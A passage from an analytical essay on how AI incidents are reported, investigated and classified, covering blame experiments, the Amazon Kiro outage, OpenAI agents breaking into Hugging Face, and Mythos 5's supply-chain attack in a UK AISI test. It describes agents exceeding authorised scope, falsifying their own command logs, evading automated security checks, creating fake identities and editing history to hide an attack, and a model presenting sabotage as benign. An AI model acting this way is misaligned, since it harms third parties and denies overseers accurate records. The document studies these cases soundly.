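There is much less evidence that the language changes anyone's views. Hou and colleagues ran one of the few controlled experiments. Between January and May 2026, they recruited people in the United States online and kept the 815 responses that passed a reading test. Most participants read seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about either large language models or recommendation systems. Half the articles described the systems in human-like terms, such as how models "think", and the other half made the same points without such language. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. In some questions, they read about a harm and ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for it.

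The researchers analysed the results with Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. The combined data for the two technologies favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 of 13 outcomes, including all three responsibility rankings, and were inconclusive on whether AI would match human teachers. To check that a single reading session could change opinions, the researchers gave another 97 people articles warning of catastrophe. Those readers took a clearly more negative view of AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change.

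This is decent evidence that a few pages of human-like language don't quickly change general opinions about AI. It is weaker evidence about blame. For language models alone, the results on how responsible the AI and the user were were inconclusive. Even the catastrophe articles did not change how participants ranked users and developers, so those rankings may be hard to change. Participants also read neutral explainers and then judged unrelated cases, such as a chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours. Nobody read that an agent "went rogue" and then judged that agent's developer. Hou and colleagues also acknowledge that repeated exposure over months could have effects that one session would miss.

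Hou and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, from 2024 and 2025, in which human-like or trust-related wording made no overall difference to how people judged AI products. They add that the effects may depend on the technology and the exact words.

Facts about what happened affect blame much more than wording has in these experiments. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In their first study, with 50 people, a user asks the system only to make money and the system chooses hacking as the means. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45. The standardised difference was 0.66, conventionally a medium-sized effect.

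A second study, with about 160 people, changed who made the decisions:

| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

Participants mostly blamed the user when the user ordered the hacking, and mostly blamed the AI when the AI chose it. Whether the AI had also chosen its own goal made almost no difference. That matters for "rogue", because Woodward and Hobbhahn disagreed over whether the word requires the model to have its own goal. If these participants are typical, many readers will blame an AI about equally whether or not it does.

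In another of their studies, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests. Participants considered the developer about as much a cause of the harm as the AI. Adding the developer barely changed how they judged the AI, but they held the user less responsible. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so a report that omits OpenAI leaves out two of the three parties the participants judged.

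How much people blame an AI also depends on how researchers ask them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, let participants assign a percentage of the fault to a generative AI system. In 292 of 389 usable responses, or about 75 percent, they gave it none. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame the AI heavily without blaming anyone else less. Neither study varied the wording of a news report, so the effect of "rogue" on blame for a real incident remains largely untested.

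### Amazon's "user error"

OpenAI's accounts emphasized its models' abilities, whereas Amazon directed attention away from its AI. In February 2026, the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

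Amazon published a rebuttal. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also said that Kiro by default asks for permission before acting, but that the employee in this case had unusually broad permissions. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes the company as saying that the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions. Amazon denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage.

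The tool could not have deleted a live system without permission to do so, but "user error" is still an incomplete explanation. The "user" was Amazon's own employee. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the tools had the same access as human operators and that Amazon required review by a second person only after the incidents. That suggests a weakness in the company's procedures as much as one person's mistake. A person with the same permissions could also have deleted the system, but might not have chosen to. If the sources are right about what Kiro decided, its choice was part of the cause.

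Amazon had a commercial reason to prefer its version, because it sells Kiro to other companies. But some of the opposing descriptions were no more careful. Gizmodo's headline, *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, treats the disputed cause as settled. The OECD monitor's entry, *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), records Amazon's explanation but accepts that there were at least two outages and describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized". That word is ambiguous here because, although nobody seems to have wanted the deletion, the engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes and the access controls let this one through.

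### A test for a headline

A writer can avoid most of these problems by establishing what was done, by which system, in what setting, under what instructions and with what harm before choosing any word about motive. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach similarly separates what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted and what Hugging Face confirmed.

| | Hugging Face | Kiro |
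|---|---|---|
| Action | Broke into another company's servers | Reportedly deleted and recreated a live system |
| System | OpenAI's research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol | Amazon's coding agent |
| Setting | Internal hacking test with reduced safeguards | AWS, with broad permissions |
| Instructions | Solve hacking exercises; exact prompt unpublished | Make certain changes |
| Harm | Loss of credentials, internal data and private code | A 13-hour interruption to a cost-tracking service |

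For the first case, the headline might be "OpenAI models given hacking exercises in an internal test broke into Hugging Face and took credentials". For the second, "Amazon service went down for 13 hours after engineers let AI agent make changes, sources say" gives the order of events without attributing the outage to either Kiro or the employee. If one of the five facts is missing, the headline can show that it is unknown. On 16 July, "Unidentified AI agents broke into Hugging Face" would have been accurate without implying that a criminal had sent them.

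Writers can add words about motive once there is evidence for them, preferably naming whoever is making the claim. These are also the words most likely to need correcting. The suggested OpenAI headline would have been accurate on both 21 July and 26 August. If it had ended with "to steal the answers", it would have been wrong by the second date.

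## Judging intent and autonomy from the evidence

A news report that an AI agent "knowingly deceived" someone implies that the agent had a goal, that it recognised a limit on its behaviour and that it hid what it did. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. "Acted autonomously" is just as vague, because it can mean that nobody gave the agent its goal or only that nobody approved its individual commands.

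### Five claims about intent

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The agent pursued a goal | It kept working towards one result and switched methods when something got in the way |
| It represented the action as forbidden | It mentioned the limit in reasoning written before the act, or it behaves differently when investigators add or remove the limit |
| It concealed the action | It falsified or hid a record, and did so because of who might see it |
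| It had a lasting aim of its own | It pursues the same aim in unrelated tasks, even when that makes the tasks harder |
| It is morally responsible | An argument about what responsibility requires, plus evidence that the system meets the requirements |

An agent can pursue a goal without being aware of any rules. A chess program pursues checkmate in this sense, and an observer can tell just by seeing it find another route when the opponent blocks one.

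It is harder to show that an agent represented an action as forbidden, meaning that information about the limit played some part in its choice. An instruction in the prompt proves only that someone put it there. On a long task, the software around the model may have condensed early instructions into a summary, or the model may have given them no weight.

Anyone who claims that an AI agent concealed something should specify from whom. An agent might falsify a record to fool an automated scorer without trying to hide anything from staff. A false statement alone doesn't prove concealment, since language models often get facts wrong.

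Incident records rarely support the claim that an agent had a lasting aim of its own, because most incidents involve a single task. If an agent cheats on a test, the goal of passing came from whoever set the test. To show a lasting aim, an investigator would have to find the same aim in unrelated work.

Many accounts of moral responsibility require an agent to understand what it is doing and be able to act on reasons not to do it, and philosophers disagree about whether any AI system qualifies. Carro and Lagnado's experiments measured how much people blame an AI, not whether it deserves the blame. A company can be responsible for an incident whether or not its software is.

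### Four questions about autonomy

A writer describing an agent's autonomy needs to establish who set the goal, who chose the steps, who approved them and who could have stopped them. In the Replit deletion, the user set a coding task, the agent chose the commands and nobody approved them one by one. The user could have stopped the agent, but only if they had noticed in time.

An agent can be autonomous in one respect and not in another, as when it chooses thousands of steps towards somebody else's goal. The power to stop an agent gives people little control if they don't know what it is doing. OpenAI could have shut down its agents on any day of the Hugging Face attack, but its staff did not know the attack was happening.

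### Ranking the evidence

Action logs are the most reliable evidence of what an agent did, because the software running the agent usually writes them and investigators can compare them with the victim's own logs. However, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own commands, apparently as small tests. Logs also give little evidence of why an agent acted.

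Replays are the best evidence of causes. Investigators restart an agent from a saved point, change one condition and count how often it repeats the act. If the agent stops repeating the act when they add a rule, the missing rule probably mattered. However, investigators need access to the model, and a replay normally takes place in a simulation, which the model may recognise as one.

The next kind of evidence is a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. The model writes this before the outcome and any accusation, so it could not have been trying to explain away a known failure. The reasoning may omit what drove the choice, but it is still more informative than what the model tells its users. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared the two in tests of sabotage. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview was continuing sabotage that it had earlier reasoned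 about, it presented its work as benign in 65 percent of cases. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, two other Anthropic models, the figure was between 5 and 8 percent.

The explanations a system gives afterwards are the weakest evidence. After Replit's agent deleted a database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, he asked it what had happened. It replied that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a catastrophic failure on its part. Many news stories quoted this as a confession.

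A language model explains its actions the way it produces any other text, by continuing the conversation so far. The agent could reread its commands and any reasoning it wrote, but it could not look back at the calculations that selected the delete command. By the time the agent explained itself, the conversation contained a broken rule, a lost database and an angry user. A person in that position would very likely apologise and might well admit to panic. The agent might have given a different account if it had been asked a different question.

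The same agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and it worked. Since the agent was wrong about something he could check, there is little reason to trust its account of its mental state, which nobody can check. An apology may still be useful as a lead. For example, the agent mentioned seeing empty database results, which an investigator could look for in the log.

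### What the Hugging Face transcripts contain

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI examining the Hugging Face attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from an unsanctioned message board that about 1,200 agents had used.

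There is strong evidence that agents recognised the attack as out of scope. Each agent had instructions to use only one specified software flaw and a warning that any other approach would fail. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the exercise.

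In a few cases the limits affected what agents did, which is better evidence that agents represented those limits than a passing mention of ethics would be. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and complied when a third agent vetoed the idea as social engineering. Such cases were rare, however. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct, and none of them did.

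The evidence is enough to show that some agents knew they were out of bounds, but not to estimate what percentage did. The search for this awareness covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, from an early set of about 285 that OpenAI had assembled by looking for signs of intrusion.

To assess motive, the investigators used AI software to label the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

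| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent was meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the software selected the scorer for about 60 percent of agents and solutions or records for about 30 percent. METR considers the two motives often hard to tell apart. The early reports that the models wanted to steal answers were incomplete but had some basis, because most of these agents were also looking for solutions or past attempts.

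The evidence that the agents concealed things from machines is much clearer than the evidence that they concealed things from people. They often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at both companies. The clearest examples of deceiving humans were malicious submissions to Hugging Face with dull, misleading descriptions. METR warns that its searches could have missed stronger cases.

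Some agents accepted a high risk of failing their own exercise to gather information for the others. The transcripts cannot establish that these agents had a new, lasting aim that OpenAI had not set. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which could explain the behaviour. The investigation did not examine that training or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

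### How far to trust an AI's reading of the transcripts

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR reports that one analysis agent initially left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and an analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the act was less worrying because other agents on the board had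 approved it. The investigators couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, though they noticed no instance of it.

The quotations deserve more confidence than the counts. A quotation in which an agent calls its planned action unauthorised shows that at least one agent wrote this before acting, no matter who found it. A figure such as 97 out of 100 depends on labelling that the investigators did not have time to check in detail. OpenAI also limited them to 30 verbatim extracts of reasoning, so many of the published examples are paraphrases.

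METR could not run OpenAI's research prototype, the model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents, so it could not repeat the attack with different instructions. OpenAI's experiments with ChatGPT's software and instructions suggest that the setting mattered a great deal, but they don't show which part of it had the effect.

### The UK AI Security Institute incident

Investigators did run replays after a different incident that July. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, where an agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and shut down every run within an hour of the alert.

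UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run out of 35 (3 percent). Most of the actions were part of a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

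That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. This is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches victims through software they trust. The agent created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly questioned the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

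The agent was almost certainly pursuing a goal, because the logs show that it kept looking for new routes to the data. The task itself may have pushed it to do so. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led agents to believe, wrongly, that no permitted solution existed, but agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to contact outsiders. AISI writes that such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

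The fake identities and edited history look like an attempt to hide something from people, but if the agent thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, it didn't believe it was deceiving a real person. Its reasoning about this was inconsistent. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent concluding that GitHub, the website that hosted the project, was "genuinely real", yet the agent seems to have treated the developers there as part of the test. In August, AISI said it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

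### Replaying the attack with a "real" target

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes AISI's attempt to find out. A model can take in only so much text at once, so during long tasks the software periodically replaces the record of the model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

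The researchers started runs from each edited summary. In some, they let Mythos 5 continue the task for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the responses to its commands, so nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

After an average of about four additions, most of Mythos 5's answers stated that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions in place, it still continued the attack in every run. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it continued in only three of 25 runs.

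The experiment doesn't quite show that Mythos 5 knew it was hurting somebody and attacked anyway, because the answers and the attacks came from separate runs. A model may recognize a danger when a question draws attention to it, yet never raise it while working. The models' reasoning gives this explanation some support. Across the models that attacked, between 11 and 57 percent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, although they could not test this without details of the training.

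The three runs in which Mythos 5 attacked despite the instruction "DO NOT ATTACK" are the closest to a knowing violation. In one of them, the model reasoned about the contradictory statements in its summary and about how to disguise the malicious code. In the other 22 runs, the explicit prohibition stopped the attack, whereas information about harm had made no difference. This is a more specific finding about what influences the model than any statement about what it "wanted".

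The researchers also examined why Mythos 5 so often called the maintainer simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model in the comparison. All 15 supported the convenient conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers saw none that supported the opposite. They say this supports the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning".

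A model's written reasoning can mislead anyone who uses it to judge intent, because it can look innocent when it justifies the model's actions in advance. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident that Anthropic had analysed earlier. The company's after-the-fact monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made its actions seem justified.

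The main weakness of the replays is that their maintainer really was simulated, so a model that noticed this could carry on attacking without being callous or careless. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. They argue that evaluators should still treat bad behaviour in a suspected simulation as important evidence, because in July the agent claimed that real people were simulated.

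The wording of the question also affected the results for other models. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) still showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. The seventh model, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, behaved better, but the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected it was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much training has improved newer models.

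Press coverage was less careful about these distinctions. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) added in its headline that the model continued "Even When Tests Flagged the Risk to Real People". Readers would probably think somebody warned the agent during the July attack, but the warnings came in later simulations. "No mercy" also implies that the agent recognised a victim and chose to be cruel. SecurityWeek's headline, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026), is fair if "ignored" means the agent failed to take harm into account, but not if it means the agent knew about the harm and didn't care. The title on the AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page says only that agents "reportedly took unsanctioned actions", which the logs support.

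The interpretation of otherwise similar acts can depend on what the agent was told. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An agent that believed those instructions would have had good reason to think its targets were fictional. By contrast, AISI's agents had internet access by design.

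### "Lessons from a Chimp"

Some researchers doubt that this kind of evidence can support any claims about scheming. In the 1970s, psychologists tried to teach sign language to apes and reported striking successes. Herbert Terrace, who ran one of the best-known projects, later reviewed film of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that many of its signs imitated what a teacher had just signed. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI scheming risks the same mistakes. It criticises the research's reliance on anecdotes and descriptive analysis, readiness to attribute human traits to AI systems and lack of a strong theory. Summerfield and many of the co-authors worked at AISI, the institute that investigated Mythos 5 a year later.

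The criticism applies to parts of the Hugging Face investigation. METR writes of agents' "altruism" towards their "peers", and its most memorable evidence is a small selection of excited remarks from a very large amount of text. Someone looking for remarks about boredom or confusion might have found those too. The count of motives is better evidence than anecdotes, but it lacks a comparison group. Agents given solvable exercises would be a useful one, since METR thinks that impossible exercises drove many agents to look for ways to cheat.

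Researchers can answer much of the objection by defining behaviour in terms that don't require knowing what a model thinks or wants, then varying the conditions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects its limits. The institute's larger evaluation follows the same approach, putting models in 100 simulated scenarios and recording whether each model carries out a supply-chain attack on somebody unrelated to the exercise. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in an earlier round of simulations, GPT-6 Astra engaged in such activity more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

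The label "motivated reasoning" is based on a list of bad arguments that other people can inspect and a count of how often each model used them, though a sceptic could fairly object to a phrase from human psychology. The researchers had to judge which arguments were clearly invalid, and because they already knew the maintainer was real, they may have been more forgiving of poor arguments for that conclusion. A second team could repeat the exercise without knowing whether the maintainer was real.

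The sceptics still have a strong case against claims that a model has a lasting aim. Neither investigation tested for one, and further counts of how a model behaves in hacking exercises would not show what it pursues in other settings.

### "80 to 90 percent" of an espionage campaign

Measurements of autonomy are also disputed. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. In its summary, Anthropic said that AI had performed 80 to 90 percent of the campaign. In its full report, it described this as a share of the "tactical" work, meaning the individual operations within each attack. It cited the pace and volume of requests as evidence but did not publish the counts behind the percentage.

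The choice of denominator can change such a figure greatly. Suppose that in one attack Claude issues 1,000 commands and runs for six hours, while people issue 150 commands, work for four hours and make all five decisions to escalate. Claude then accounts for 87 percent of the commands, 60 percent of the working time and none of the decisions to escalate.

Anthropic's account of what people did was more informative than its percentage for Claude's share of the work. People chose the targets and intervened at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign, such as approving the use of stolen credentials or deciding what data to take. They had also told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company on defensive tests. Even if Claude did 90 percent of the work, that would not show that it internally represented the work as forbidden.

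Dan Goodin reported in Ars Technica that outside security researchers doubted the claim. Hackers have used automated tools for decades, and a simple scanning program can send nearly all the commands in an attack without anyone calling it autonomous. Critics also pointed to the low number of successful break-ins. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the attackers had to check its results. Other researchers complained that Anthropic had not released the technical traces that would let defenders confirm the account.

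The comparison with scanners is only partly fair, because a scanner follows a fixed procedure, while Claude reportedly chose its next steps based on what it had found. The complaint about missing data is harder to answer, because without a definition of the unit of work, nobody else can reproduce the 80 to 90 percent figure or compare it with one for another campaign.

The questions about autonomy produce a clearer comparison:

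| | Hugging Face | UK AISI test | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | OpenAI, though agents also gave one another assignments | AISI | The attackers |
| Who chose the steps | The agents | The agent | Mostly Claude |
| Who approved them | No person, but sometimes other agents | Nobody | The attackers, at a few critical points |
| Who could have stopped them | OpenAI, once it knew, and Hugging Face, which cut off access | AISI, once it knew, and the maintainer, who refused the code | The attackers at any time, and Anthropic once it found the accounts |

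The espionage campaign is the only one of the three with a published autonomy percentage, but also the only one in which people approved the most harmful steps.

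## Assigning an incident to categories

Incident databases reduce arguments over intent and autonomy to a word or two. Coders, the people or programs that label incidents, have to choose from a short list such as "intentional", "unintentional" or "other". Counts of incidents by type depend on those choices.

The AI Incident Database lists three taxonomies: CSET's AI Harm Taxonomy, the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, and the MIT AI Risk Repository. They describe different aspects of an incident, so one incident can have labels from all three.

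### What each taxonomy describes

CSET's taxonomy describes harm. It counts an event as an "AI harm" if an entity suffered harm, or faced a reasonable chance of it, and the harm is directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. A 2018 crash in Arizona qualifies because a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian after its AI struggled to recognise jaywalkers as pedestrians. A 2017 crash in Delhi, in which a driverless metro train hit a wall, does not qualify because staff had failed to deploy the brakes after a maintenance check.

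CSET separates tangible harm, such as injury, financial loss or damaged property, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or psychological distress. Coders agree more often about tangible harm because an outsider can verify a broken arm but not distress. In one case CSET's annotators discussed, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, but others might argue that the fans or the referee suffered emotional harm.

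CSET also has a field for autonomy, with three levels listed on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page. At level 1, the most autonomous, the system operates with no simultaneous human oversight. At level 2, a person watches and can override it in real time. At level 3, the system only makes suggestions, and a person decides whether to follow them. A single level works for a car but not for the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, because the agent chose most steps alone and people approved the most harmful ones. The field also doesn't record who set the goal.

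GMF describes technical causes. Coders record what the system was for (such as face recognition), what technology it used (such as a transformer, the design behind most language models) and what went wrong technically. They mark each label "known" or "potential" and attach the passage from a news report that supports it. For example, the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists "generalization failure", in which a system performs poorly in situations unlike its training data, as a known cause of 68 incidents and a potential cause of 24.

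GMF is a poor fit for misuse because, as Paeth and colleagues point out, a deepfake can do harm without any technical failure. GMF therefore leaves out many recent cases. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most resulted from how people used the systems.

MIT has two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy has three fields: entity (whether an AI or a human was the main cause), intent, and timing (before or after deployment). The domain taxonomy sorts risks by kind into seven domains, such as "misinformation", and more than 20 subdomains.

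AIAAIC and the OECD both classify harm. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) sets out AIAAIC's scheme, which focuses on the people affected. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) credits this scheme with capturing harm to people who never used the system. The OECD uses the kinds of harm listed in its definition of an incident.

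### Coding the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in fits awkwardly into even the basic fields of the AI Incident Database. *Incident 1604* lists OpenAI as a developer, a deployer and a harmed party, and it includes Hugging Face's servers among the "implicated AI systems", although they were the target. The table shows how each taxonomy's published definitions apply to the same event.

| Taxonomy and field | Plausible label | Could careful coders differ? |
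|---|---|---|
| CSET: harm | Intangible: theft of private code and data | Yes. The cost of the clean-up might count as financial loss, which is tangible |
| CSET: autonomy | Level 1 | Probably not. Nobody at OpenAI was watching the attack |
| CSET: test conditions | Developer's test in controlled conditions | Yes. The test began in a sandbox, but the agents attacked live servers |
| GMF: technology | Transformer, "potential" | Yes. The "T" in GPT stands for "transformer", but the main model was an unreleased prototype |
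| GMF: technical failure | Unsafe exposure or access, "known" | Yes. A coder could instead choose a fault in training, which had sometimes rewarded cheating |
| MIT: entity | AI | Yes. People set the test and reduced the safeguards |
| MIT: intent | Unintentional | Yes. OpenAI did not want the break-in, but the agents broke in to pass a test |
| MIT: timing | Other | Yes. The prototype was internal, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale |
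| MIT: domain | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Yes. "Privacy and security" also fits |
| AIAAIC: harm | Harm to Hugging Face | Yes. Its customers may have suffered harm too |
| OECD: harm | Harm to property | Yes. Taking private code might breach intellectual property rights |

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Dubach reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, and a coder who knew what the customers lost could fill in the AIAAIC row with more confidence. But no further fact about the models would settle whether the incident happened before or after deployment, because MIT counts a system as deployed once end users have it, and they had only one of the two models.

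The version of the taxonomy that CSET adapted for AIID covers only three kinds of intangible harm: harmful content, unequal treatment of protected groups, and violations of rights or democratic norms. CSET recognised that privacy violations were relevant but left them for a later edition. A coder who doesn't count the clean-up as financial loss could therefore record none of the listed harms for one of the best-known AI incidents of 2026.

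The subdomain is also hard to choose. The closest match is probably 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Its definition includes reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way it is scored, and this fairly describes what the agents were doing. But its title suggests that the models had a lasting aim of their own, and investigators had no good evidence of that. Someone who saw only the title in a chart could easily mistake it for a finding about motive.

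### The trap in "intent"

MIT's intent field records whether the harm was an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, but its definition doesn't specify whose goal. In a deepfake scam, the goal is the scammer's, so the harm is intentional. In the Hugging Face case, the label depends on whether the coder considers OpenAI's goal or the agents'. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that there was "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. His statement supports "unintentional" if the coder considers OpenAI's goal, but it doesn't settle the label if the coder considers the agents'.

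The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives exact counts for 988 incidents:

| Field | Label | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
| | AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% |
| | Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% |
| | Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| | Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |
| | The other two domains together | 40 | 4% |
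| Entity | AI | 699 | 71% |
| | Human | 281 | 28% |
| | Other | 8 | 1% |
| Intent | Unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| | Intentional | 416 | 42% |
| | Other | 12 | 1% |

MIT's own tracker covers more incidents; the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the total as 1,600. MIT reports that about half are intentional, that malicious actors are the largest domain, and that the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. The initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, which gives earlier figures, lists 426 incidents in the malicious-actor domain. Of these, 329 were in the subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which also includes blackmail and humiliating sexual imagery.

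Most of the intentional incidents in the table appear to be people misusing AI. If every incident in the malicious-actor domain is intentional, that domain accounts for 283 of the 416 intentional incidents, or 68 percent. A headline such as "Half of AI incidents were intentional, MIT finds" would therefore be accurate but misleading, because many readers would picture software that meant to do harm, especially in a week when the news was about rogue agents.

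It would be a worse mistake to multiply the 71 percent of incidents labeled "AI" by the 42 percent labeled "intentional" and report that AI deliberately caused 30 percent of incidents. That figure would be right only if the labels were independent, which is unlikely because fraud is usually both human and intentional. The totals do show that some incidents have both labels. Even if all 281 "human" incidents and all eight "other" ones were intentional, the remaining 127 intentional incidents would have to be labeled "AI".

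Those 127 or more incidents need not involve scheming. MIT's example of an intentional risk is an AI that somebody has programmed to deceive, and its definition of the "AI" entity includes a system that generates harmful content. The subdomains give a better idea of how rarely coders saw anything like scheming. Of the 261 incidents in the system-safety domain, 253 are in the subdomain for lack of capability or robustness. The other eight are in the remaining subdomains, which include "AI pursuing its own goals".

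A more informative headline would be "About half of recorded AI incidents are deliberate, and most of those are people misusing AI". A writer who wants to know how often people built or used an AI system to do harm could use a CSET field instead. The field, on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, records whether the AI was "intentionally developed or deployed to perform the harm", which makes it clear that the intent is people's.

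The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline* reports that the shares of incidents classified as intentional and as human-caused have both risen every year since 2021. Over the same period, the share due to lack of capability or robustness has fallen. That share could fall even if the number of such failures was growing, for example if deepfake scams increased faster, so the decline does not show that AI systems fail less often.

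### When a language model does the coding

Nobody coded MIT's 1,600 incidents by hand. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes the original procedure, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet:

1. The software collects all the reports that AIID holds on an incident.
2. The model summarises them, identifies the harms and assigns a domain, a subdomain and the three causal labels.
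3. In a separate request, the model rates the severity of harm in ten categories, such as physical harm and financial loss. It sees only a structured list of the harms, because commentary in the news reports had led to errors.
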